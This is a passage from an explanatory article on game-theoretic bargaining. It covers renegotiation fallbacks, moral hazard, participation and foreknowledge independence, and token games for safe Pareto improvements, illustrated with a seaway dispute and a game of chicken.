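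The delay also leaves time to find a better deal. Under an additional rule, Bob could offer that, if both stop, he will pay Alice 1 and publicly admit that she is braver. He would lose 1 instead of 20, and she would gain 11 instead of 10.

The parties still race, because the first to publish has the advantage, but the loser can yield instead of crashing. This protection disappears if parties can bind themselves elsewhere, so the shared system would have to be used so widely that outside commitments were less convenient or less credible. It would also have to keep decisions secret during the delay, because Alice could pressure Bob by revealing her decision early, just as she could by locking her steering wheel. One of the system's rules lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment, but Alice could get around this by announcing her decision and paying a trusted agent to seal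 and submit it for her.

### Will protected parties demand more?

A renegotiation program leaves the original demand unchanged, but having a fallback may lead its owner to choose a bolder demand. Economists call this *moral hazard*, as when insured drivers take less care. In the doomsday example, A might demand 70 percent instead of 50 if it no longer feared the device. If B expects this, B may refuse to add a fallback.

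Center on Long-Term Risk describes two conditions that might prevent this:

- ***Participation independence*:** A demands the same amount as it would if B had not joined the arrangement.
- ***Foreknowledge independence*:** A demands the same amount as it would if it had known in advance that B would not join.

Suppose A demands 60 percent whether or not B joins, but would have demanded only 50 had it known that B would stay out. A meets the first condition, so B loses nothing by joining. But the prospect of a fallback has raised A's demand, which makes a collision more likely if B stays out. The second condition rules out such an increase. Some researchers consider this condition essential, but the agenda says the exact argument for it is unclear and treats both definitions as provisional.

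Both conditions are hard to verify. B can test A's finished program against different opponents, but this doesn't reveal what A was thinking when it chose the number in the program. It might help if A handed the decision entirely to an AI with a surrogate goal, because B would then need to check only the goal, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

The proofs by DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that opponents won't punish a party for offering a fallback. If A offers one only to opponents who don't press A harder, those who do will lose the offer. This reasoning is less convincing for an opponent that never intended to use the fallback, since it might take A's willingness to renegotiate as weakness and demand more. According to the agenda, the 2024 program with sets of fallbacks also needs reworking, because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

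The proofs assume that the parties commit independently of each other. Unpublished work at the center suggests that the main argument still holds without this assumption, but the researchers have not fully checked it. The assumption matters because a party that can broadcast its commitment first may influence what the other chooses.

Oesterheld has pointed out another gap in the theory. A safe Pareto improvement may be better for everyone than the parties' usual way of bargaining but still not be each party's best option. A country free to issue any instructions might prefer a third set to both the old ones and the safer ones.

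### Making clashes cheaper without making them more tempting

Another way to meet the objection is to improve all the outcomes together, so that a clash remains just as unattractive compared with the others. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) does this with a *token game*. The parties first agree on what they will do for each combination of choices. They then write their choices on paper, reveal them at the same time, and carry out what they agreed for that combination.

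In their example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can send its navy or just announce a claim.

| Choices | Payoffs without the token game | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The token game changes every payoff v to 0.6v + 2. Because the formula is the same for every payoff, a country should still send its navy only if the other is less than 3/13, or about 23 percent, likely to do the same.

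By contrast, suppose the countries only reduced the damage of a naval clash from −10 to −4. In the random equilibrium, the chance of a clash would rise from about 5 to 18 percent, and each country's average payoff would fall from 1.54 to 1.14. With the token game, the chance stays at 5 percent and the average payoff rises to 2.92.

The countries improve the peaceful outcomes by holding lotteries over the whole seaway, including the parts inside each other's established territory. Neither would dare claim all of it alone, because that would cause international outrage. If both write "navy", they toss a coin to decide between joint control and a real naval war.

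Outsiders can check afterward whether the countries kept their promises, so courts or concern for reputation might enforce the agreement without anyone having to inspect how either government thinks. But if the coin lands on war, both countries would rather break the agreement. If they expect to break it, sending the navy becomes less frightening and the objection applies again.

The method also fails in the standard game of chicken. When one driver swerves and the other does not, no agreement can help one without hurting the other, so those payoffs must stay the same. That requirement determines the formula, so the method cannot improve the payoffs from a crash.

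A follow-up, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), adds an outside bettor to a game of chicken. Each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The drivers play a token game and promise that if both choose to go straight in it, they will actually swerve and pay a combined 24 to whoever holds a certain contract. Each then ends up with −9, the same as in a crash.

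The drivers sell the contract before they play. In the random equilibrium, each goes straight one time in six, so the payment falls due one time in 36. That makes the contract worth 24/36, or two thirds. If the bettor pays that price, the drivers' combined average rises from 5.33 to 6, the most they could get in any outcome. Each still has just as much to fear from a clash, but nobody crashes. The bettor also has a reason to insist on payment, while the two countries in the seaway dispute have no such reason to insist on war when their coin lands on it.

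The drivers must not bind themselves to any strategy before the sale, because they could then raise the price by making a clash more likely. The bettor must have no influence over their choices, and the price has to stay secret until they have played, because they might infer from it what the bettor expects. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also assume that the parties can pay any amount. This may be reasonable in a commercial dispute, but no government could pay a sum that hurt as much as nuclear war.

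Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often such methods would help, leaving out outside bettors, by generating 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player. Token games with payments between the players produced safe Pareto improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt, because the players could use them to shift gains from one to the other.
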